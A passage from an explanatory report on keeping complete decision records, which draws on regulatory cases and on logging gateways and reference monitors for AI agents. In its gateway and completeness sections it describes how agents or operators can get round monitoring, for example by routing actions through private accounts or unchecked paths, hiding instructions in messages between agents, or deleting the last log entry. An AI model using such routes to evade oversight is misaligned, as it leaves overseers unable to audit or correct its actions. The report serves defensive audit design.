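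The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Both reviews started from published audits, so neither could reveal an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to it. Complaints from candidates might have revealed such employers, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP, and few candidates know enough about an employer's methods to complain.

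DCWP agreed to add interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would let officials see how an employer uses a score. It also has more staff and money, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) counts algorithmic decision-making among the early priorities of the department's new commissioner. The city has a similar difficulty with its own AI systems. City & State (2026) reports that another audit by the Comptroller noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that number does not show what share of their tools the agencies reported.

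### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Once someone has fixed the scope, an auditor can ask how much of it the log contains and how much each entry explains. *Auditable Agents* defines separate measures for these, in terms of the actions of AI agents. The *action coverage rate* is coverage applied to such actions:

action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded detail / all relevant actions

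*Record fidelity* measures the quality of the entries that exist. For each recorded action, the auditor lists the fields needed to reconstruct it and calculates the share that the log contains. Record fidelity is the average of those shares.

Suppose an agent takes 100 relevant actions and the log has entries for 98 of them. Each entry needs five fields: the tool used, the instructions given to it, the result, who asked for the action, and the approval. Eight entries have all five fields, and the other 90 have only the name of the tool. The action coverage rate is 98%. Record fidelity is (8 × 1 + 90 × 0.2) / 98, or about 27%. An operator could truthfully advertise 98% coverage, but an auditor could check the approvals for only eight of the 100 actions.

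The action coverage rate also depends on which actions count as relevant. *Auditable Agents* leaves that to "the deployment context", and if no relevant actions occurred, the rate is 100% by convention. An operator could therefore score 100% with an empty log by defining "relevant" narrowly enough to exclude everything its agents do.

An agent's work also has phases, such as attempts, approvals and retries, and a log can include the final action while omitting what led to it. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of the phases that occurred that an auditor can detect and classify from the log. Suppose an agent queries customer records and tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, and the agent rewrites it, obtains approval and sends it. If the log contains only the query and the final email, an auditor can identify two of six phases, or 33%. The auditor cannot tell whether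 the agent sent an ordinary email or found a way around a block.

This measure gives a short phase the same weight as a long one. A log that omits one phase in ten scores 90% whether the missing phase lasted one step or 1,000. *Auditable Agents* therefore adds the *gap burden*, the total length of the missing phases, measured in steps or time.

Researchers can calculate these figures exactly in a test where they control every action, but an auditor of a real operator usually has to estimate them. If the log contains no approval phase, the agent may have skipped approval, or a person may have approved the action without the software recording it. *Auditable Agents* treats telling skipped phases from unrecorded ones as an open measurement problem, and suggests that software could log a marker at the start and end of each phase. A start marker without an end marker would reveal a gap. But an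 action taken outside the logged system would leave neither marker, just as it leaves no gap in numbered entries.

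## How decisions have escaped required records

Large organisations have repeatedly made decisions outside the records that the law or their own rules required them to keep. Some staff were hiding what they did, others found it easier to use an unrecorded channel, and in some cases the software could not keep the record. An auditor needs a different check for each of these causes.

### Business messages on private phones

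A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients and for themselves, to keep all communications about their "business as such". Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* notes that the phrase dates from 1961 and that the SEC has never defined it. The rule covers messages, not decisions, but a message may be the only record of an instruction to buy a bond.

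Firms archived email and chat on company systems, but staff also discussed business by text and WhatsApp on their personal phones. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, over this practice. The SEC said the practice was firm-wide and not hidden within the firm. Supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy also texted about business.

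The gap in the archive mattered because the SEC needed the messages for other cases. JPMorgan had often responded to SEC subpoenas and requests, sent in numerous investigations, without searching employees' phones. The SEC then opened inquiries at other firms. Those that settled in September 2022 had collected messages from the phones of a sample of senior and junior bankers and traders. This works only if staff have not deleted the messages, and at Senvest Management, an investment adviser that settled in 2024, some employees had set their phones to delete messages after 30 days.

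Compliance Week's *Table SEC CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts combined SEC and CFTC penalties for off-channel communications at nearly $3.6 billion. The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion of its own since fiscal year 2022, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The largest penalties reached $200 million (Futures & Derivatives Law Report, 2025). In August 2024, 26 firms agreed to pay $392.75 million. Three of them had reported themselves and paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million, which the law firm Seward & Kissel describes as less than they would otherwise have paid. Penalties are therefore a poor guide to how many messages a firm failed to keep, and none of these totals measures what share of its messages any firm archived.

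The January 2025 round involved 12 firms and more than $63 million, according to BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* suggested it might be the last, because the US administration was changing. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has since called the campaign "not the way a regulator should act", as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025) reports. Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers in 2026 that the SEC would no longer prioritise cases concerning only off-channel messages, according to Nicodemus (2026).

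The SEC now criticises these cases for identifying no direct harm to investors. But investigators may need the missing messages to find such harm, so failing to identify it is weaker evidence that none occurred than it sounds. FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M* reports that, when the SEC announced the August 2024 cases, it said the failures had deprived it of messages in its investigations. The article also reports that the failures involved supervisors and senior managers.

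The duty to keep messages still applies. In a fraud case against Arete Wealth Management, a federal judge let charges over off-channel messages proceed and rejected the argument that the rule was too vague (Choe and Patrone, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). But the rule may soon cover less, because the SEC scheduled two recordkeeping proposals for October 2026, and one would clarify or remove the "business as such" test (ThinkAdvisor, *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?*, 2026).

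Firms could have found the problem earlier by sampling phones, as they later did for the SEC. They could also have asked clients for their copies of messages about selected trades. A client who had also used a private phone might have had no archived copy, but the messages would probably still have been on the phone.

### A fraud list beside the case files

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, recorded suspicions of fraud in an application called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility, from November 2013 to February 2020. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported its investigation of FSV in *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). A taxpayer who faced a fine had a right to inspect the case file, and the tax authority's own policy required its systems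 to log changes to data. Because of FSV, neither the files nor the logs fully showed how the tax authority treated people.

FSV contained 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people, some of them children, and about 30,000 business owners. Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation* gives the number of people as 270,000, which is roughly the sum of the two groups. The entries included anonymous tips, police reports and the results of algorithms used to find suspicious tax returns.

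Many entries were wrong or out of date. When staff imported suspicious returns in bulk, they ticked a box marked "fraud" by default. One employee explained that about 80% of the returns in that process had needed correction, but accepted that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent. Two of the three departments that entered suspicions generally didn't record the outcome of an investigation, so people whom investigators had cleared could remain on the list as suspects.

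Being on the list could change how the authority treated someone. Staff might manually check a return that the software would otherwise have processed automatically, ask for more evidence, or reject a claim. In some cases, the authority automatically refused a request for a personal payment plan because the applicant was in FSV. According to answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the authority also reclaimed benefits from 105,000 of the 270,000 people. The list did not necessarily cause these repayment demands, since the authority also reclaims benefits for ordinary reasons, such as a rise in income.

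Most people on the list did not know about it. The authority's letters asked them for information without mentioning FSV. A work instruction from 2017 told staff who were considering a fine to remove documents that could identify an informant from the case file, because the taxpayer had a right to see the file. Protecting informants is a legitimate aim, but after these removals a taxpayer could read the whole file without learning what had prompted the investigation.

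FSV's logs recorded which employee had opened which screen and when, but not whose data the employee had viewed, changed or exported. Nobody reviewed the logs unless there was a fault or an incident. In the last year, staff used the export function an average of 3.4 times per working day, and a single export could contain 20,000 to 30,000 entries. One employee exported all the benefits entries from 2016 to 2020 for an analyst who did not have access to FSV.

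The authority's staff identified serious problems long before the public heard of the list. A privacy scan found several in April 2018, and by January 2019 a fuller assessment had concluded that the authority should replace FSV. In May 2019, the authority reduced the number of users from over 5,000 to about 1,300 by changing the application's internal web address, but 5,123 employees still had active permissions when FSV closed.

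Journalists asked the finance ministry about FSV in early February 2020. The ministry's data protection officer first saw the assessment on 20 February and advised the authority on 26 February to stop using the data. The authority switched FSV off the next day. It also deleted 279,332 entries that it considered too old to keep, just over half of the total, but the regulator analysed them from a backup.

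The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €3.7 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). The largest part, €1 million, was for processing the data without a legal basis. The rest was for an unclear purpose, inaccurate data, excessive retention, poor security and the late involvement of the data protection officer. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer relays the regulator's conclusion that the authority had worked in a discriminatory way.

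An auditor who had never heard of FSV could have found it earlier by comparing the tax authority's access roles with the systems that the authority said it used to assess taxpayers. The authority controlled access to software through a central identity system, which by 2018 included roles that gave access only to FSV.

This would not have revealed the copies. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) reported 47 internal emails with lists that, in most cases, showed only whether someone was in FSV. It added that staff had also recorded suspicions elsewhere and that more lists might still be found. To find the effects of such lists, an auditor could have started with a sample of refused payment plans and asked staff to trace each refusal to a reason in the case file.

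The tax authority closed FSV without giving staff a lawful alternative. It almost stopped using tips about possible fraud after 2020, according to later advice from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

### Remote changes to Post Office accounts

The UK Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 2000. Fujitsu ran the system, which recorded sales, payments and cash deliveries and calculated how much money each branch should have. When a branch had less than that, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (Holroyde, 2021), the Court of Appeal considered the cases of 42 people convicted of dishonesty after the Post Office prosecuted them, and quashed 39 of the convictions.

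Fujitsu kept copies of the transaction data in an audit store. Digital seals and sequence numbers would reveal changed files and missing messages there, but they could not show whether the right person had entered a transaction, or whether a branch's equipment had lost one before it reached the store.

Fujitsu staff could change the data before it reached that protection. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that they could insert, edit or delete transaction data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the version of Horizon that branches used until 2010, they could also make an inserted transaction look as if it had come from the branch, in which case the audit store would have contained a properly sealed entry that named the wrong person.

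The record lacked the decisions of the Fujitsu staff. A complete log would have included each remote change, who made it and on what authority. But Fujitsu had no log of privileged users' access before October 2009, and until July 2015 the log showed only when they logged on and off. Fujitsu's *Remote Access Report* treats logging separately for several routes into the system, including database administrators, a role called APPSUP and a tool for correcting transactions. A good log of one route would not show what staff had done through the others.

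Horizon could also lose data by accident. When engineers replaced a counter terminal in the older version, the new terminal rebuilt its records from other machines. If it came back into use too early, it could overwrite messages, and the claimants' expert thought that a transaction could disappear completely. Fujitsu's note on this fault, created in 2000 and last updated in 2007, refers to 88 incident reports. The Post Office accepted that the fault existed but argued that its effects were temporary.

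Other faults produced wrong reports from intact records. In its first months, the Horizon system sometimes missed transactions when summarising a branch's accounts, and one branch's summary showed a false shortfall of £52,814.29. The transactions themselves were unaffected, so running the report again would probably have given the right answer. Fraser found no evidence that the Post Office had demanded payment of this sum, but a subpostmaster who trusted such a report could have paid money they did not owe.

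These problems became public largely because subpostmasters disputed their shortfalls and hundreds of them sued. Their expert could then study Fujitsu's internal incident reports. Fraser concluded that the older version of Horizon was not remotely robust. Wyn Williams, who chairs the later public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that this version could make errors. Yet for as long as it was in use, the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate.

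Automatically notifying the branch of every remote change would have exposed the practice much sooner. Subpostmasters also needed their own copies of transactions. One subpostmaster reported a £323.32 discrepancy on 29 June 2000, but the branch's data had already been archived by the time the complaint reached Fujitsu's specialists. The specialists asked the subpostmaster for more information, such as the transaction's identifier, before they would investigate, and the complaint went no further. Fraser treated the discrepancy as evidence of a defect.

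### Unapproved AI at work

Many organisations approve particular AI tools, record what staff do with them and require staff to disclose any other use. A reviewer who consults a private chatbot can avoid all these controls. Much of the published evidence on how often this happens comes from security software companies, which benefit from alarming figures.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees surveyed, 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Almost half said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as uploading sensitive company information to a public chatbot.

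Neither figure is the share of employees who use unapproved tools, because people can also hide their use of an approved tool or break the rules by giving it data it isn't supposed to receive. The survey also counts people rather than decisions, so an employee who once used a chatbot to reword an email counts as much as one who uses it to rank every job applicant.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark. They found that 83% of workers used chatbots when their employers encouraged it, compared with 47% when their employers did not. Some of that 47% may have been approved use, because an employer may allow a tool without encouraging it.

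The American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes medical journals, requires authors to disclose their use of AI and prohibits peer reviewers, who advise editors on which papers to accept, from using it. In 2025 it reported the results of running detection software on past submissions, which revealed far more AI use than had been declared. About 23% of abstracts and 5% of reviewers' reports from 2024 probably contained AI-generated text, but fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed using AI. Detection software makes mistakes, and it cannot identify a reviewer who took a chatbot's advice and then wrote the report personally.

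An employer could make a similar comparison with its network records, which show connections to AI services from company computers, or with expense claims for subscriptions. Neither would reveal an employee's use of a free chatbot on their own phone. Counting is even harder for AI agents, because one employee can connect an agent to a work account and trigger hundreds of actions. Records from approved agents may also have gaps, since some coding agents' records omit tool calls.

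### Concealment, convenience and bad design

Most of the bankers and traders seem to have texted because it was convenient. People who are not trying to hide anything have little reason to delete their messages, so checking a sample of phones is likely to reveal the texts. A firm can also reduce this texting by making the recorded channel as quick to use as a private one. The same applies to an employee who uses a private chatbot because the approved one is slow.

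When someone deliberately conceals decisions, an auditor needs evidence that person cannot alter. If a trader's phone deletes messages after 30 days, an auditor who inspects it two months later won't find them, but the client may still have a copy. Colleagues may also know about the messages, and protecting people who report them gives the auditor another source. Lower penalties for firms that report themselves can help when managers discover the practice, but help less when the managers are concealing it.

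An employee who has texted clients openly because it was convenient may start deleting the messages once the firm bans the practice. Checking a sample of phones, which worked well before the ban, could then find fewer messages even if staff sent just as many.

When bad design causes a gap in the log, staff may not know that anything is missing, so even honest staff and whistleblowers can't report it. An auditor can look for such gaps by carrying out a known action and checking what the log records. The Dutch tax authority did this in 2020, after the regulator asked about FSV's logs. Its staff added and changed entries in a test version and checked the log after every step. The log did not show whether a user had saved a change. The same test in 2013, when FSV came into use, would have revealed the fault almost seven years earlier.

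A single system can need all of these checks. FSV's designers gave it inadequate logs, and staff exported lists because that was a convenient way to share them. The work instruction also kept informants' documents out of case files on purpose, and better logs would not have restored those documents.

Known cases cannot show how common off-log decisions are, or how common each cause is, because they include only those that somebody discovered. Suppose that 60 organisations have shadow systems that staff use for convenience and 40 have shadow systems that staff conceal. If outsiders discover half of the first group and 5% of the second, they will know of 30 convenience systems and two concealed ones. Concealed systems would make up 6% of the known cases but 56% of the undiscovered ones (38 of 68).

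## Sending every action through a recorded channel

An operator can prevent some off-log decisions by making its staff and AI agents act only through a *recorded channel*, a path such as a gateway that logs every action passing through it. If the firm's agents could send contracts only through such a gateway, the 500 unapproved contracts would either have log entries or never have gone out. Ensuring that no other route exists is difficult, and computer security researchers have been working on this problem since at least 1972.

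### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share a computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. The study was more worried about a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. It recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

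- **Always invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
- **Tamper-proof.** A user who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely, or they cannot know that it works correctly and that nothing skips it.

Anderson's example of a failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write data elsewhere, GCOS III did it on the program's behalf, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Testers had broken into it several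 times. Anderson adds that if they had failed, the system's security would have been unknown.

The first requirement is usually called *complete mediation*. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) traces the term to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who required a check on every access to every object.

A reference monitor, which controls access, can also write a log. In ordinary software, each programmer decides whether a piece of code records what it does, so the log's coverage depends on many people's habits. If the monitor writes an entry before it lets an action proceed, no action it controls can take effect without an entry, even if the programmers forgot about logging. An auditor can then look for ways around the monitor instead of guessing which entries are missing.

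### A gateway for AI agents

Several designs from 2026 apply this idea to AI agents. Suppose one of the firm's agents wants to email a contract. In a gateway that combines features of these designs, the following happens:

1. The agent sends the gateway a request that names the tool, the recipient and the attachment. The agent does not have the password for the mail system. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), it puts a named placeholder where the password would go.
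2. The gateway gives the request the next number in its sequence, so that even refused requests have numbers.
3. The gateway checks the request against the firm's rules. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) stresses that it must check the details as well as the tool, since a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running does no harm until an agent sets the number to zero.
4. The gateway writes the request and its decision to an append-only log. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), it denies the action if it cannot reach the log.
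5. If the rules allow the action, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real password, sends the contract and records the result.

The log needs one entry before each action and another after it, in case something crashes. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. Their design writes one entry when a tool starts and another when it finishes. A crash in between leaves a start without a finish, from which the auditor can see that the action may have happened.

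These steps apply only to requests that the agent sends to the gateway. *aiAuthZ* describes three measures against an agent that bypasses the gateway. A scanner reads the agent's configuration and reports a failure if the agent has built-in tools, such as a web browser, that overlap with the gateway's. Network rules confine the agent to an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. The third and strongest measure is keeping the passwords on the gateway, because an agent that finds another exit still cannot log in to the mail system. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a further restriction, in which the firm's cloud services reject any change that arrives without the gateway's credentials.

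Withholding passwords would not have stopped the 500 contracts, because the sales team owned the private messaging account and could have given the agent the password. Only the network rules would have blocked that route, and they apply only to agents running on the firm's network, so a salesperson could still run an agent on a personal laptop.

A designer who tries to put a check on every path can still miscount the paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway built into an experimental operating system, originally claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system went through a check. The claim was withdrawn after a new count on a running machine in July 2026 found 59 paths, of which 43 (73%) were checked. The new count included only synchronous paths, in which the agent waits for a response, so there may be others. The share of actions checked can also differ from 73%,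 and would be zero for an agent that sent everything through one unchecked path.

### What a missing number reveals

Suppose the gateway receives five requests.

| Number | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay an invoice | Allowed |
| 2 | Send a contract to customer A | Refused, no approval |
| 3 | Send a contract to customer B | Allowed, after a manager turned off the approval rule |
| 4 | Issue a refund | Allowed |
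| 5 | Close an account | Allowed |

The operator deletes entry 3, so the log now runs 1, 2, 4, 5. The auditor can see that an entry is missing between the contract for customer A and the refund, but not what the request was. To hide the gap, the operator would have to renumber the last two entries. If the gateway signs each entry together with its number, the operator cannot do this without the gateway's signing key. The operator could still claim that the gateway crashed just after assigning number 3. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the gateway's crash reports, to check that claim.

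Numbering, like a hash chain, does not reveal the deletion of the last entry. Tallam tested this weakness by deleting one record at random from a hash-chained log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions and missed those that removed the last record. Adding a separately attested copy of the latest hash revealed every deletion. The miss rate was as high as 11.8% because the test logs were short. In a log of 12,000 entries, a random deletion has a 1 in 12,000 chance of removing the last one. But an operator choosing what to delete could remove the end of the log every time.

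Suppose the agent sends a contract to customer C through the private messaging account between requests 3 and 4. The gateway never receives a request for the contract and assigns number 4 to the refund as usual, so the log still runs from 1 to 5 without a gap.

### Completeness for named channels

HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues that numbers agents' actions outside the agents' control, extends this method to five capture points. It records an action when an agent:

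- calls a language model
- uses a tool
- sends a message to another agent
- writes to its memory
- delegates a task.

The recorders are separate from the agents. Each channel has its own sequence of entry numbers, and a missing number raises an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives.

Several capture points give the auditor some evidence about actions that avoid one of them. If an agent writes a contract with the firm's language model and sends it through a private account, the log contains no tool call for sending it but does contain the model call that produced the text, so the auditor can ask what happened to the contract. If the agent also used a different model on a different machine, the log would contain neither call. Agents could also hide instructions to one another in ordinary messages, which the log would record without revealing the instructions.

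Before the agents start work, the operator seals and publishes a profile that lists the channels with recorders and the known channels without them. An investigator can then tell evidence that has gone missing from evidence the operator never arranged to collect. The profile also prevents the operator from deciding after an incident that the channel involved was never meant to have a recorder.

Sardianos and colleagues describe their guarantee as *channel-relative completeness*, meaning completeness for actions that pass through named channels, with no claim about other paths. They say that any claim of completeness first requires a list of the unrecorded channels. However, the operator can list only the channels it knows about, and may leave out some of those. The sales team's messaging account would probably not be on the list. If a customer later produced a contract from that account,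 the sealed profile would at least prove that the operator had not disclosed the account.

The audit records in Tallam's design are "complete by construction" in the sense that each record contains everything it should about one ruling. Every time the system rules on a proposed action, it produces a single record of who delegated the authority, which rules applied, and whether the network, identity, device and data controls carried out the ruling. An action that the system never ruled on has no record.

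Tallam also claims that the system is present at every point in an agent's work where someone could observe a violation. This requires the agent's software to let the system intervene at seven points, from forming a plan to sealing the record. All current agent software allows this just before an action takes effect, but little of it does when the agent forms a plan. Software that allows only one of the seven has what Tallam calls a mediation coverage of 1/7, or about 14%. Tallam recommends starting with the point just before an action takes effect, and makes another channel-relative claim, that the log will then be complete for the points the system covers.

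Guda and colleagues have a theorem. Their software reads all the log entries for one applicant's case and returns "COMPLETE" if and only if five conditions hold:

- Every step carries the case number, and the sequence has no gaps.
- The agents used only the tools they were allowed to use.
- They relied on approved policies that were in force at the time.
- They sent language models only data with personal details removed.
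- An auditor can reconstruct the basis of the decision from the entries.

The proof assumes, among other things, that no tool can run without going through the gate that checks and records it. Suppose an agent makes four tool calls through the gate, and a separate script makes a fifth call directly. The log's entries are the same as if the fifth call had never happened, so the software can still return "COMPLETE". Guda and colleagues call this kind of bypass the dominant practical failure mode. Their design sends any case without a recorded tool call to a human reviewer. This would catch an agent that bypassed the gate throughout a case, but would miss one that bypassed it once and made its other calls through the gate.

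Their experience also shows that a recorded channel can produce entries that are little use to an auditor. In the original system, the log entries for tool calls had no case numbers, so internal auditors could not connect them to decisions about particular applicants. The engineers had to change the interface of every tool to fix this.

### What hardware attestation adds

Anderson's study assumed that the computer's owner was honest and that a user might not be. With a decision log, the auditor may suspect the owner. The firm's administrators control the gateway and could install a modified version that sends some contracts without recording them.

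*Hardware attestation* can detect this substitution. When the gateway starts, the machine's processor computes a hash of the software it is loading and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. If the hash matches that of a version the auditor has already inspected, the auditor has good evidence that this machine loaded that version. HANSARD keeps its recorders' signing keys in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that the machine's administrators are not supposed to be able to read. With attestation, an auditor can then link signed log entries to the inspected software.

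The inspected version may still have faults. *aiAuthZ* passes all 58 of its tests, which include forging receipts and trying to edit or delete log entries, but tests find only the faults somebody thought to look for. This is why Anderson wanted the mechanism to be small. An auditor is more likely to find an unrecorded path in a gateway that does little besides check, record and forward requests.

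Attestation cannot show that no other machine exists. Suppose two firms have identical attested gateways, but the second firm also has an ordinary laptop in another office, on which an agent sends contracts from a private account. The auditor receives equally good attestations from both firms, because the laptop produces none. Zhao's argument about two histories with the same log therefore applies to attestations too, and attesting more gateways would not help.

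Attestation is more useful when an unrecorded machine would need something that only the attested one has. If the gateway created the password for the firm's mail account and has never released it, an unrecorded laptop cannot send email from that account. The auditor then has to establish that nobody issued a second password, which the mail provider may be able to confirm. Similarly, an AI laboratory could keep its strongest model only on attested machines. But if someone has already copied the model elsewhere, attestation will not reveal the copy.

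### Delay, outages and privacy

The delay from a gateway can be small. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a firewall that checks agents' tool calls before they run and keeps a signed log. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of the delays were about 23 milliseconds or less. Language models typically take between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so an agent that made 100 calls in a row would lose about one second in a task lasting minutes. HANSARD would record much more than tool calls, and Sardianos and colleagues have not tested whether a busy system could handle the extra load.

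False alarms may be a bigger problem. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a firm whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would get 120 false alarms a day. Each would give someone a reason to use a private account instead, so an overly strict gateway could reduce the log's coverage.

Mandatory logging also means that nothing can be done while the log is down. If the log in *Bounded Agents* were available 99.9% of the time, the agents would be unable to act for nearly nine hours a year. A delay is probably acceptable when a firm is sending a contract, but it may not be when a hospital is ordering a treatment. Letting actions proceed unrecorded during an outage would give a dishonest operator a reason to cause outages. As a compromise, the gateway could keep numbering requests and store the entries itself until the main log returns. The operator would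 have more time to delete an entry, but the missing number would usually expose the deletion.

A log that nobody can alter also creates a privacy problem. In *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, Oswal (2026) points out that a log of agents' actions accumulates email addresses, payment notes and record numbers that nobody can delete without breaking the chain. Oswal's design reduces this problem by restricting, field by field, what may leave the system where the agent runs. For an email, the result is as follows.

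| Field | What leaves the agent's system |
|---|---|
| Number of attachments | The number itself |
| Recipient's address | Only the domain, such as example.com |
| Subject and body | Nothing |

The recipient's domain is enough to apply a rule about emailing outside the firm. Before removing any details from a request, the agent's software computes a SHA-256 hash of the full request, and the log stores that hash. An auditor who later obtains the original request can hash it and check that the two hashes match. Since the hash always covers the full request, the operator can change which fields it discloses without invalidating older entries.

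The design still leaks some information. Anyone who has the log can test guesses against a hash, which would be easy for a payment described only by a well-known payee and a round amount. Oswal also reports that the first version of one rule for removing identifiers left in the identifier it was supposed to remove, a kind of mistake that can't be undone once the entry is in a permanent log.

A more serious problem for an auditor is that the part of Oswal's system that approves and records requests never receives the full requests, so it has to accept whatever hash the agent's software reports. Oswal replies that the customer runs that software, and a false hash would corrupt the customer's evidence about its own conduct. This is reassuring if the customer wants an accurate record, but the firm in the example is the customer, and it would benefit from logging the hash of an approved contract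 after sending an unapproved one.

A gateway that carries out the actions itself can avoid this problem. It receives the full contract to send it, so it can compute the hash and then discard the text. The gateway would hold personal data briefly, which Oswal's design avoids, but the permanent log would contain no more than before. The operator would also have to keep any field that determines whether an action is in scope, such as a contract's value.

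## Making unlogged actions ineffective

A *relying party* is a person or system, such as a bank, customer or computer, that must accept the operator's action before it takes effect. It can refuse any action that comes without proof of a log entry. The operator can still make decisions outside the log, but they have no effect where a relying party refuses the resulting actions. If all the firm's customers rejected contracts without proof of a logged approval, the sales team could still send its 500 contracts through the private messaging account, but none would take effect.

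Zhao suggests a small version of this, in which the mail gateway delivers an agent's email only if it finds a permission from the authorisation server. That check would have stopped the unauthorised email of 6 March. It also makes the auditor's task easier, because the auditor can attempt an unlogged action and see whether the receiving system refuses it.

### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already do this on a very large scale. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a *certificate*, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that domain name. Organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and a hacked or careless authority can give a criminal one for the bank's domain. *SoK* (2023), a survey of public logs, describes how hackers broke into one authority, DigiNotar, and obtained hundreds of rogue certificates. According to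 *SoK* (2019), a survey of how websites delegate and revoke trust, Google developed Certificate Transparency after several such incidents, including false certificates for google.com. Certificate Transparency makes certificates public so that domain owners can find any they did not request.

A website obtains a logged certificate as follows:

1. The authority prepares a *precertificate*, which has the contents of the planned certificate, and submits it to several public logs.
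2. Each log's operator returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, a promise to add the certificate to the log's Merkle tree within a fixed period.
3. The authority puts these promises inside the final certificate and issues it to the website.
4. A visitor's browser checks the promises and refuses the certificate if there are too few.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for one valid longer. At least two different organisations must run those logs. An authority that wanted Chrome to accept a secret certificate would therefore have to persuade at least two log operators to sign promises and break them. Chrome rejects a certificate without enough promises, but the policy does not treat such a certificate as a violation.

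Chrome has required the promises for certificates issued since the end of April 2018. Safari checks for them too, and *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) puts the two browsers' combined market share at over 90%. Firefox began requiring them on desktop computers in February 2025, according to Mozilla's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). An unlogged certificate is now of little use to an ordinary public website, because most visitors would see an error.

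An auditor can conclude that certificates these browsers accept almost always have log entries, but cannot conclude that every certificate has one. Several kinds escape the check:

- **Certificates from private authorities.** Many companies run their own authority for internal sites. Chrome checks only certificates from authorities in its default list, as DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, notes, and Firefox has a similar exemption.
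- **Certificates that an administrator has exempted.** Some company policies turn off Chrome's check on the company's computers.
- **Certificates shown to an outdated browser.** Chrome stops checking if its list of approved logs is more than 70 days old. Otherwise an old copy might reject good certificates because it did not recognise a new log.
- **Certificates used by other software.** According to Red Sift's *Certificate Transparency visibility gap*, almost everything except browsers ignores the logs, including mail servers and programs that connect to one another.

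*Expect-CT Lite*, a proposal for wider checking, describes an attack in which a criminal tricks a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for someone else's domain and asks it not to log the certificate. Browsers would refuse the unlogged certificate, but a mail server might accept it.

Extending the check to other software has been difficult. Some app developers copied Chrome's list of approved logs into their own products, and those apps broke when Google changed the list. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* prohibits this use.

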